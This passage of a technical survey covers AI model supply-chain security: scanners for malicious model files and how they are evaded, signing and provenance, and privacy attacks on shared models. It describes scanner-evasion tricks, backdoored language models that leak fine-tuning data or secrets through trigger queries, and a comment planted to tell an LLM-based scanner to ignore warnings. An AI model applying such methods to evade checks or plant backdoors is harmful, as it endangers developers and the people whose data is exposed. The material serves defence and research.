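Of the seven malicious files, four were labelled "Unsafe", two were labelled "Safe" and one received no label. Two of the four harmless files were also labelled "Unsafe". Using several scanners helped because Protect AI and JFrog each caught attacks that the other missed, but it also meant that a false alarm from either one was enough to get a harmless file labelled "Unsafe".

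The two Skops results are the most worrying. No scanner on the hub supported the Skops format, so the "Safe" label meant only that the scanners had found nothing in files they could not properly check, and "not scanned" would have been accurate.

PickleScan and ClamAV flagged none of the eleven files. PickleScan relied on the file's extension, so it missed the renamed pickle. It flagged the same file as malicious when the extension was .pkl or .pt, but reported "not a pickle" when it was .json or .keras.

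### Evasion and a newer scanner

Qin and colleagues describe two ways of getting past PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling. One exploits differences in how the scanner and the software that loads the model read files. Toolkits such as PyTorch can read pickle instructions from inside several kinds of archive, and a scanner that doesn't unpack an archive the same way misses the instructions that will run. All three scanners failed to scan any of the seven files of this kind that earlier researchers had made.

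The other method hides the name of a dangerous function. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table first, so a number leads to a function the scanner would have flagged by name. ModelScan missed both test files that used this method, and Fickling couldn't read them. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it didn't recognise the part of Python that manages the table.

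Their own scanner, DITTO, avoids the first problem by having the real toolkit open the file, so it gets the same instructions the toolkit would run. It then follows the instructions one at a time, but records each risky step instead of carrying it out. After removing routine steps, it uses a language model to check whether the remaining steps are a normal part of loading a network. For one malicious model, this cut a record of 258 steps to two, which showed the file using the function eval to run the attacker's code.

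Qin and colleagues compared the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates exclude files a scanner failed to analyse.

| Scanner | Files analysed | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

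DITTO did much better, but the comparison probably favours it because about two-thirds of the test files came from the researchers' own study of existing scanners' weaknesses. The test also included only 92 malicious models, so a scanner that misses 1% of attacks would still have about a 40% chance of catching them all.

As with backdoor scanners, most of DITTO's alarms would be false when attacks are rare, even though its false-alarm rate is only 0.7%. Zhao and colleagues found about 21 malicious models per 100,000 in pickle formats. If DITTO scanned 100,000 of these and caught all 21, it would also flag about 700 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 34 would be real. Someone could check 700 reports by hand, especially as DITTO explains each verdict, but a warning would still probably be false for a user who sees nothing else.

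DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. The figures above are for a version of DeepSeek. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The 24 it missed were obvious, harmless demonstrations that did things like print a message. Whether missing them counts as an error depends on what a scanner is for. JFrog, for example, treats a model that only opens the Windows calculator as a missed threat, because an attacker could easily replace the calculator with malware.

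An attacker could also write text in the file to mislead the language model. In one preliminary test, Qin and colleagues hid an attack behind a comment telling the model to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still caught it. One such test is little evidence that DITTO would catch attackers who can keep trying different wording.

### Who uses flagged models

A warning about a model matters only if people might use it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took a list of 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database in January 2026 and searched for the models' names in code on GitHub. They also looked for software packages, fine-tuned models and Hugging Face Spaces connected with the flagged models.

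| Where the models appeared | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned descendants |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These numbers show that developers often use models despite public warnings, but not that thousands of projects contain malware. Nguyen and colleagues rely on the database's labels and do not check each model for malicious code themselves. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database labels models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, and anyone can dispute a finding.

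The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test file from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automatic software checks. Ultralytics/YOLO11, an object detector, has the most descendants of any flagged model, 100 of the 419. Qin and colleagues examined a file from that repository and found it harmless. It had set off three scanners because it used getattr to fetch one of the network's own functions.

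Descent from a flagged model is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Developers normally save fine-tuned weights to a new file, which wouldn't contain an attacker's code from the old one. The developer who opened the original file is most at risk. Only 43 of the 419 descendants had warnings of their own, although many may never have been scanned. Of the 24 descendants of one popular sentiment-analysis model, only four had switched to safetensors.

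The true number of projects that load flagged models could be lower than 5,040, because a mention in code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. It could also be higher, because the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running.

Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers use these models, in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They mapped how each model's name moved through the program and searched for patterns that recurred. There were four:

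- The program passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It downloads or loads the model only if some condition holds.

None of these patterns included a check of the model's provenance, such as comparing the file with a known fingerprint. The conditions only decided things like which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but a search for common patterns could miss the few developers who do check.

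They also found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model, and concluded that 553 met the conditions for the reported weakness. This figure is probably too high for up-to-date software, because it includes programs that don't mention PyTorch's weights-only mode or Keras's safe mode, which recent versions turn on by default. The 48 places where developers had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run are clearer cases of risky behaviour.

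One reason warnings have little effect may be that Hugging Face shows them on the model's web page, which developers don't have to open when their code downloads the model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing a warning during the download instead. Many toolkits use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models, so changing those functions would reach a large share of developers. It would also show false alarms to more of them unless the scanners improved.

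### What users understand by "safe"

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. The results cover the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. These participants looked at short programs that loaded someone else's model and rated their comfort with each program from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about hidden code |
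|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

With safe mode on, only eight people still worried about hidden code, and half of them were security specialists. Safe mode does block some attacks, so people should feel more comfortable with it on, but the researchers had found three ways around it.

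The best evidence that the names of settings matter is how people judged Keras and PyTorch with their protective modes turned off. A malicious file can then run arbitrary code in either toolkit, yet 44 people worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. Turning off a mode called "safe" apparently sounds more dangerous than turning off one called "weights only". The result is suggestive at best, because the toolkits differ in other ways and the researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts.

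Scanning had a similar effect on trust. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face. However, Hugging Face labeled two working attacks "Safe" even though its scanners couldn't read their format, so the label doesn't guarantee that a scanner understood the file and found nothing wrong.

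## Proving where a model came from

Scanners judge a model by its contents. A developer can also check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. Three properties are easy to confuse here:

- **Integrity** means that the files are exactly the ones the publisher released.
- **Authenticity** means that they really come from the publisher the user has in mind.
- **Trustworthiness** means that the model behaves well and its files do no harm.

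Cryptography can reliably establish a model's integrity and authenticity, but not its trustworthiness. Suppose Google released an Inception-v3 with weights altered the way Ji and colleagues altered theirs. A clinic that checked the file would correctly conclude that it came from Google and that nobody had changed it since. The model would still misclassify the attacker's chosen photograph, because the check involves only the file's bytes and the publisher's key, not how the network behaves.

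The check is still worth making because a clinic that trusts Google then doesn't have to trust the hub, the network connection or whoever last edited the download page.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The usual one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Cornelißen could therefore identify the malicious model on Ollama without downloading it, by comparing the hash that Ollama listed with the one in Düzgün's analysis.

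A hash posted next to a file gives little protection, since an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this because only someone with the publisher's private key can create a valid one, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

A language model usually comes as several files, such as the weights, a configuration file, a chat template and a tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments. The publisher signs them as follows:

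1. Hash each file.
2. List the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest, and publish the signature alongside the model.

The user then does the following:

1. Check the signature on the manifest with the publisher's public key.
2. Hash each downloaded file and compare the result with the manifest.
3. Load the model only if everything matches.

Loading has to come last because a pickle file can run code as soon as it opens.

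The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, turned this procedure into a standard in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard works with any model format and several kinds of key. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

Publishers who sign only the weights leave the rest of the release unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that people often change after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would stop that attack, but according to the paper, open model hubs rarely do this.

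### Sigstore and the public log

The user also needs to know that a public key belongs to the right publisher, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe, possibly for years. Sigstore, a free service first built for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*:

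1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and creates a new pair of keys.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity, typically for about ten minutes.
3. The publisher signs the model and records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
4. The publisher throws the private key away.

The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and get a valid signature. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity granite.preview@ibm.com.

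Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should adopt this kind of signing now, because attackers are already exploiting its absence. They cite the web as a precedent. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates vouching for websites, and engineers later created public logs of all such certificates. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, though they don't prevent one from being issued. A log of model signatures would similarly let publishers spot signatures they never made and let users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else.

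To the objection that the tools and the field are changing too fast for a standard, the paper responds by proposing to build signing into hubs rather than into the toolkits that keep changing. To the objection that any workable solution would add too much overhead, it responds with measurements. These also address a 2018 objection from Ji and colleagues, who doubted that signatures would be efficient for models of several gigabytes.

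| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

These times are for a powerful machine with 128 virtual processors. They jump once a model no longer fits in the machine's 240 GB of memory, because reading from the disk then becomes the bottleneck. The largest model takes half an hour, while downloading it would take about five hours over a one-gigabit connection. Inception-v3 is less than 100 MB, so file size is no reason to leave it unsigned.

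### When the signer is the attacker

The hardest case for signing is a backdoored model with a valid signature from its own publisher. How much the log helps depends on how the backdoor got into the model.

If the publisher deliberately planted something harmful in the model file, the signature still passes every check. It is then useful mainly as evidence, because the publisher cannot easily deny having released that exact file.

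If a thief takes over an employee's account and uses it to sign an altered model, the signature is still valid. The log will contain an entry the company did not expect, but someone at the company has to be watching the log to notice it. Users who download the model before someone notices get no warning.

A dishonest employee could avoid leaving any such entry by altering the weights before the company signs them. Nvidia, for instance, signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature would also cover any earlier tampering. The threat is realistic, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a model's training. Signing intermediate versions during training could help investigators find when a change happened, but not whether it was malicious.

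### How the wrong model reaches a user

Attackers do not need to break any cryptography if they can get people to download the wrong model. In 2017, Gu and colleagues showed how easy this was with the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained models. It listed its 39 models on a wiki page, so an attacker could change a link to point to a backdoored model and supply a hash that matched it. Attackers could also break into the server that stored the weights, or swap the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted.

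The Zoo's download script checked hashes, but people who downloaded files by hand could skip this step. Gu and colleagues found one model whose file did not match its listed hash. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. The model's author had probably updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, but a real attack could have gone unnoticed in the same way. Another 22 entries listed no hash.

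Model hubs have a newer version of this weakness. A program usually asks Hugging Face for a model by account and model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could re-register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name.

This is harder to notice when the original organisation has moved its models to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so users' programs keep working and users have no reason to update the address. If an attacker then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs download the attacker's model.

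Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the computer running it. This worked on both, though on Google's they reached only an isolated environment with limited access. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google has scanned for abandoned models every day since the two researchers reported the problem in February 2025, but that September the researchers warned that the underlying risk remained.

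Attackers can also choose a name that looks familiar. In the fake Qwen2 campaign of autumn 2026, 31 repositories on seven accounts posed as small test versions of the model. According to Antipov, they had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them for MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny. The malicious code ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code, and Hugging Face's scanners did not detect it. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

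Finally, a repository can change after people have started using it. The owner of the Mir2k models added the malicious templates four days after creating the repositories. Someone with a stolen access token could do the same to a respected model. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that researchers once found 1,681 leaked tokens for Hugging Face accounts.

Version pinning protects against many such changes. Hugging Face gives each saved version of a repository its own identifier. A program that requests a model by name alone normally gets the latest version, but one that also specifies the identifier gets exactly that version or an error. The table compares pinning with checking a signature.

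| How the wrong model arrives | Checking the signature | Pinning an exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a public listing | Works if the user knows which publisher to expect | Works only if the user got the identifier or hash before the edit |
| Someone takes over an abandoned name | Works if the signature is tied to more than the account name | Works |
| Someone uses a look-alike name | Works only if the user insists on the real publisher's signature | Does not help |
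| The owner adds something malicious later | Does not help | Works if the pinned version was harmless |
| A thief uploads to the owner's account | Works if the thief cannot also sign as the owner | Works if the pinned version was harmless |

ThreatRoundup's account of the attack implies that pinning an earlier version would have kept out the malicious Mir2k templates but not the hidden Windows program.

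Pinning also blocks useful updates, so a developer has to review new versions and move the pin by hand. A pin can't restore a model that its owner has deleted. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model, copying it to storage that the organisation controls, and loading it only from there.

### Bills of materials and broken lineage

A signature identifies who released a model, but not what they made it from. A bill of materials is meant to record those inputs. In a proposal on Sigstore's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean describes it as an inventory of a model's components, training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies. A separate provenance record describes how the publisher built the model.

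The bill of materials for a clinic's mole classifier might list the hash of the Inception-v3 weights the clinic started from, the source of its skin images and the version of TensorFlow it used. If someone later found a backdoor in Google's 2016 weights, the clinic could quickly check whether it had used them. Such records are scarce. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) studied 760,460 models because little was known about how they depend on one another.

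A bill of materials is also only its author's claim, and signing it does not make it true. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers also release a short code calculated from their training data. A publisher could later use the code to prove that a particular photograph was or was not in the data, without revealing the rest. The code would not prove that the publisher trained the model on that data. There are methods for proving this, but none is yet practical for large models.

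Fine-tuning breaks the cryptographic link between a model and its origin. When a clinic fine-tunes every layer of Inception-v3, nearly every weight changes, and Google's signature no longer matches. The clinic can sign the result, but outsiders can't confirm that it started from Google's file unless they can repeat the training with the clinic's private images. Freezing the feature extractor makes the link easier to preserve, since anyone with the finished weights can compare those layers with the original. Using an adapter makes it easier still, because the adapter can be a separate file that leaves the original and its signature intact. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that ordinary signing also becomes harder when a system combines several models, adapters and templates as it runs.

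Even a copy that nobody has trained further can have a different hash from the original. Ji and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a model stored with 16-bit numbers differs from the same model stored with 32-bit numbers. For example, a weight of 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 in a common 16-bit format. Accepting near-identical copies would be unsafe, because their attack needed only tiny changes to the weights. They suggested that publishers release and sign a separate version for each platform.

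That works when the publisher makes every version, but other people make many of the quantized copies that users run. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found none with enough published information to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. GGUF has no field for recording details such as the compiler and processor, which can affect how numbers are rounded.

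The score of zero reflects poor record-keeping more than a technical barrier. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published details, they could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. Once they added two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the network, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor.

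Signing the quantized copy doesn't solve this, because a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy as easily as a faithful one. Repeating the conversion would expose the backdoor, but not a fault in the original weights, which an honest conversion would carry over. One draft standard records the hashes of the original, the copy and the conversion tool, and sets an allowed error for each layer. Liu and Tsai warn that a carefully targeted change could stay within those limits. So the part of Ji and colleagues' objection about number formats still holds for most third-party copies.

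### Adoption in 2026

Publishers have started signing models, but few users seem to check the signatures. The OpenSSF project released version 1.0 of its free signing software in April 2025, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the software. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organisations still have to set up their own checks when they download models to run. The software company Red Hat offers a tool that verifies a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts. Nguyen and colleagues found no common code pattern for checking a model's provenance among individual developers.

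Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of models used this option. The Python Package Index, the main source of Python software, dropped a similar feature after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

OpenSSF proposes that hubs automatically sign each model on upload using the uploader's hub account, check the signature, and mark the model as "signed". This would probably raise adoption far more than asking publishers to manage keys. But if a signature relied only on the account name, anyone who re-registered that name could sign as its previous owner, so hubs would also need to prevent the reuse of old names. Users might also take "signed" to mean safe, when the Mir2k models could have correctly carried the label because they came from Mir2k.

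## What shared models can leak about private data

A network's weights can reveal something about the data it was trained on. Checking where a model came from protects the person who downloads it, but not the people whose data was used to train it. A publisher's training data can leak to anyone who downloads the model. A supplier can also alter a pretrained model so that a user's fine-tuning data leaks back to the supplier. A clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model on patients' photographs and then publishes the result faces both risks.

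### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set, while extraction means recovering the record itself. In membership inference, the attacker usually has the record already and learns only whether the model was trained on it, but that can be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives the example of a model for treating one disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train it also learns that the patient has the disease. Membership in a mole classifier's training set reveals less, because the set includes harmless moles, but it would still show that someone had been a patient at the clinic that supplied the data.

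The attack works because a network tends to fit its training examples slightly better than new ones. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, found that a method called LiRA was usually the strongest:

1. The attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without it.
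2. The attacker notes how confident each imitation is in the right answer for that record.
3. The attacker checks which half the real model's confidence resembles more.

An attack that is accurate on average can still be useless against individuals. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training set. An attack that finds half the members and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 50 members and 45 non-members. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, nearly everyone it flags is a member. Researchers therefore now report how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

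Most published membership inference attacks, which try to identify a model's training records, fail strict tests of precision. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) assumed that one candidate record in ten was in the training data and required at least 95% of the records an attack flagged to be correct. Only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset passed, and some attacks with perfect precision identified only about one to three training records.

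But a low average risk can hide a high risk for a few people. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), earlier work by Knolle and colleagues found that membership inference was almost perfect for some patients. The 2026 paper also reports a harm that needs no attacker. Training on a patient's old records shifted the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when their health had changed. Some people who contribute data could therefore be misdiagnosed later because the model responds partly to their identity instead of their disease.

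Results on medical models vary. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) found a small but measurable leak in a model that answers clinical questions, while *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no clear separation between members and non-members of the training data in a model of health records. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tested reusable feature extractors for heart recordings. The leak was worst for small or single-institution groups of patients and much weaker for large, varied datasets. However, the non-members came from other datasets, so the attack may partly have detected differences in recording equipment.

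Bai and colleagues also found that more training examples per class generally made attacks weaker. The number of layers the developer retrained made little difference to the strongest attacks, so freezing the feature extractor does not protect against them.

Inception-v3 carries almost none of this risk because Google trained it on ImageNet, which is public, so anyone can check whether a photograph was in the training set. A network trained on hospital records carries more risk because the list of patients is secret. The clinic's model combines public pretraining with private fine-tuning, and the sensitive part is what the fine-tuning added.

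### Recovering training images

Extracting training data is harder than membership inference, but possible when the training set is tiny. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) used a classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor to recover the feature vectors of training images, then turned those vectors into images.

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) assume an attacker who knows the published weights, how the developer trained the new layers and what sort of images the developer used, but has none of those images. The attacker trains 2.56 million small classifiers on similar images, then trains a separate network to reconstruct one of a classifier's training images from its weights.

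A reconstruction can resemble a training picture by luck, especially if the attacker produces a generic face or digit. Maciazek and Allison therefore measured how often a reconstruction also matched a training set not used to train the classifier. The table shows the success rates under a matching rule strict enough to keep these accidental matches to 1%.

| Pictures | 10 training images | 40 training images |
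|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Animals and vehicles | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The face classifier's ten-image training set contained only one picture of the person it was meant to recognise, which the attacker tried to recover. The steep fall at 40 images is reassuring for anyone training on thousands. The pictures were also at most 64 pixels wide, so the results don't show that anyone could recover a detailed photograph of a mole.

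### Pretrained models that capture fine-tuning data

A dishonest supplier can extract much more private data by tampering with the pretrained model before sharing it. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed how to alter a model so that fine-tuning copies individual training examples into its weights. These backdoors are meant to steal data, unlike those that change predictions.

The basic component, which they call a data trap, is one unit of the network. It computes

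h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the unit's input, such as a list of pixel values, w is its list of weights and b is a constant. The attacker chooses w and b so that w·x + b is positive for only about one training example in 1,000. For every other example, h is zero and training leaves the unit alone. When an example does activate the unit, training changes its numbers as follows:

- change in w = −η·g·x
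- change in b = −η·g

Here η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to h. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private example. Suppose a three-pixel picture has values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and η·g is 10. The three weights fall by 2, 5 and 9, and b falls by 10. The attacker, who knows the starting values of w and b, divides 2, 5 and 9 by 10 to recover the pixel values.

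Thousands of later training steps could overwrite this record, so the trap must activate only once. For any later input z, the update lowers w·z + b by η·g·(x·z + 1). Pixel values are never negative, so in the example the drop is at least 10. If this drop keeps w·z + b below zero for every later picture, the unit never activates again and the stolen values stay in place.

This requires g to be large and positive, which happens when the network misclassifies the captured example. The attacker therefore connects the unit to the output so strongly that activating it makes the network predict a roughly random class. With C classes, that prediction is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, which is about 99.9% for the 757 classes in Esteva's system but only 50% for a classifier with two classes, benign and malignant. If the prediction is right, the trap stays open and can wreck the model. A two-class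 mole classifier is therefore a poor target, unless the supplier also provides the last layer, for example by publishing a ready-made medical classifier for clinics to fine-tune.

The attacker needs to alter the model once, before the victim downloads it, and later read the fine-tuned weights. The victim also has to train the layers that contain the traps. Feng and Tramèr built traps into two widely used networks, ViT for images and BERT for text, and recovered dozens of training examples. The recovered photographs were grey and coarse but recognisable, and some of the recovered sentences matched the originals almost word for word.

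An attacker who can only query the finished model can do less. Feng and Tramèr recovered images from a small, simple network with fewer than 10,000 queries. They also showed that a backdoor can make membership inference perfect. The attacker prepares a unit that activates for only one chosen photograph, so the weights leading from it change only if that photograph was in the fine-tuning data. This works even if the developer freezes the extractor, because those weights are in the new last layer.

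The data traps lowered ViT's accuracy on a set of images of everyday objects from 95.0% to 82.6%, a loss that a careful developer would notice. Feng and Tramèr suggest hiding it by starting from a larger model. They report only runs in which fine-tuning did not break down, and they did not test data traps in convolutional networks like Inception-v3.

Another paper from the same month, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes an attack that alters pretrained models to make ordinary membership inference more accurate. The paper recommends that publishers release checksums (file hashes) as a partial defence.

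Language models can leak far more through queries. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat questions from their training data when given a special instruction. After a developer fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 private examples, the same instruction made it repeat the developer's questions. The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of them exactly, or 94.9% if they already knew the opening words. The attack depends on the developer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which several popular toolkits do by default. Training only on the answers would probably weaken the attack considerably.

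### Theft through the model's code

All these attacks rely on ordinary training to store the data. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead put the attack in the Python code that comes with some models and runs if the developer allows code from the repository. They report that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need this permission.

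During fine-tuning, the attacker's code searches the training text for patterns such as passwords, phone numbers and access keys. It gives each secret a numbered query and covertly trains the model to answer that query with the secret. Once the developer puts the model into service, the attacker sends the queries in order. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model has made up. The developer's computer can be offline throughout, because the secrets are stored in the model.

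Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets and used a code attack to recover 98.4% to 100% of them exactly. Performance on the intended tasks fell by less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of the secrets, though they had designed it to steal whole questions, not random strings. The code attack's success rate on a small model fell to 67% when secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%. Four code scanners and 30 reviews by AI models did not detect the attack.

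| | Data traps | Language model trained to repeat questions | Malicious model code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Examples that happen to activate a trap | Many of the developer's questions | Secrets that fit chosen patterns |
| Access needed after fine-tuning | The final weights, in most cases | Queries | Queries |
| Does refusing the repository's code stop it? | No | No | Yes |

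### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, including one patient's photograph in the training data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

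This example uses ε = 1, so e^ε is about 2.72, and ignores δ. If an attacker's test wrongly labels 1% of people outside the training data as members, it can correctly label at most 2.72% of the people in the data as members. The same formula limits what an attacker can learn about one person. If the attacker starts out 10% sure that someone was in the data, the odds are 1 to 9. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most 2.72, which makes the attacker at most 23% sure.

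| ε | e^ε | Most members found, at 1% false positives | Most that 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 69% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. It also applies to a single record, and a patient may have several. If a patient has five photographs in the training data, removing each one can multiply the probability of a given output by up to e^ε, so the guarantee for that patient weakens from ε to 5ε.

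DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, computes a weight adjustment for each example, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to their sum before updating the weights. The proof of its privacy guarantee makes no assumption about the starting weights, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker has tampered with the pretrained model. A trap planted in the model to capture training examples can still activate, but the size limit caps each example's effect on the update and the noise obscures it.

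Many developers choose a large ε because known attacks leak much less than the theory allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe when the pretrained model is untrusted. With their membership backdoor, the lower bound on the actual ε was 64–73% of the theoretical maximum, or about 5.8 for a model trained with ε = 8.

In Li and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD with ε = 4 stopped the theft completely, but the model lost more than half of what it had gained from fine-tuning. The privacy guarantee holds only if the training program applies DP-SGD correctly, and malicious model code running inside that program could switch it off.

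### What privacy costs in accuracy

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for medical images in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections, using different starting weights and levels of privacy. The table shows the average AUC; random guessing would give 50%.

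| Starting weights | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| DINOv3 (1.7 billion web images) | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Other chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Other chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, even a weak privacy guarantee lowered performance by 12 percentage points. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) found a similar pattern: performance fell from 88.8% to 76.6% at ε = 8.6 and to 74.5% at ε = 1. The noise added for privacy does the most harm to a network that still has a lot to learn, so pretraining on X-rays helps far more with privacy than without it.

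The pretrained model that makes privacy practical for one hospital's patients was trained on another hospital's patients, who may have no such protection. Private pretraining extends the privacy guarantee to them. In this study, it still beat ImageNet pretraining at every level of privacy, but scored about five points lower than ordinary pretraining on X-rays.

### A clinic that publishes its model

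Suppose a clinic fine-tunes Inception-v3 on its patients' photographs and wants to share the resulting model. It can rule out data theft through model code by using the version of the network built into a standard toolkit. Starting from a verified copy of Google's weights makes data traps very unlikely. If the clinic started from a stranger's copy instead, publishing the fine-tuned weights would give that stranger the access the traps require.

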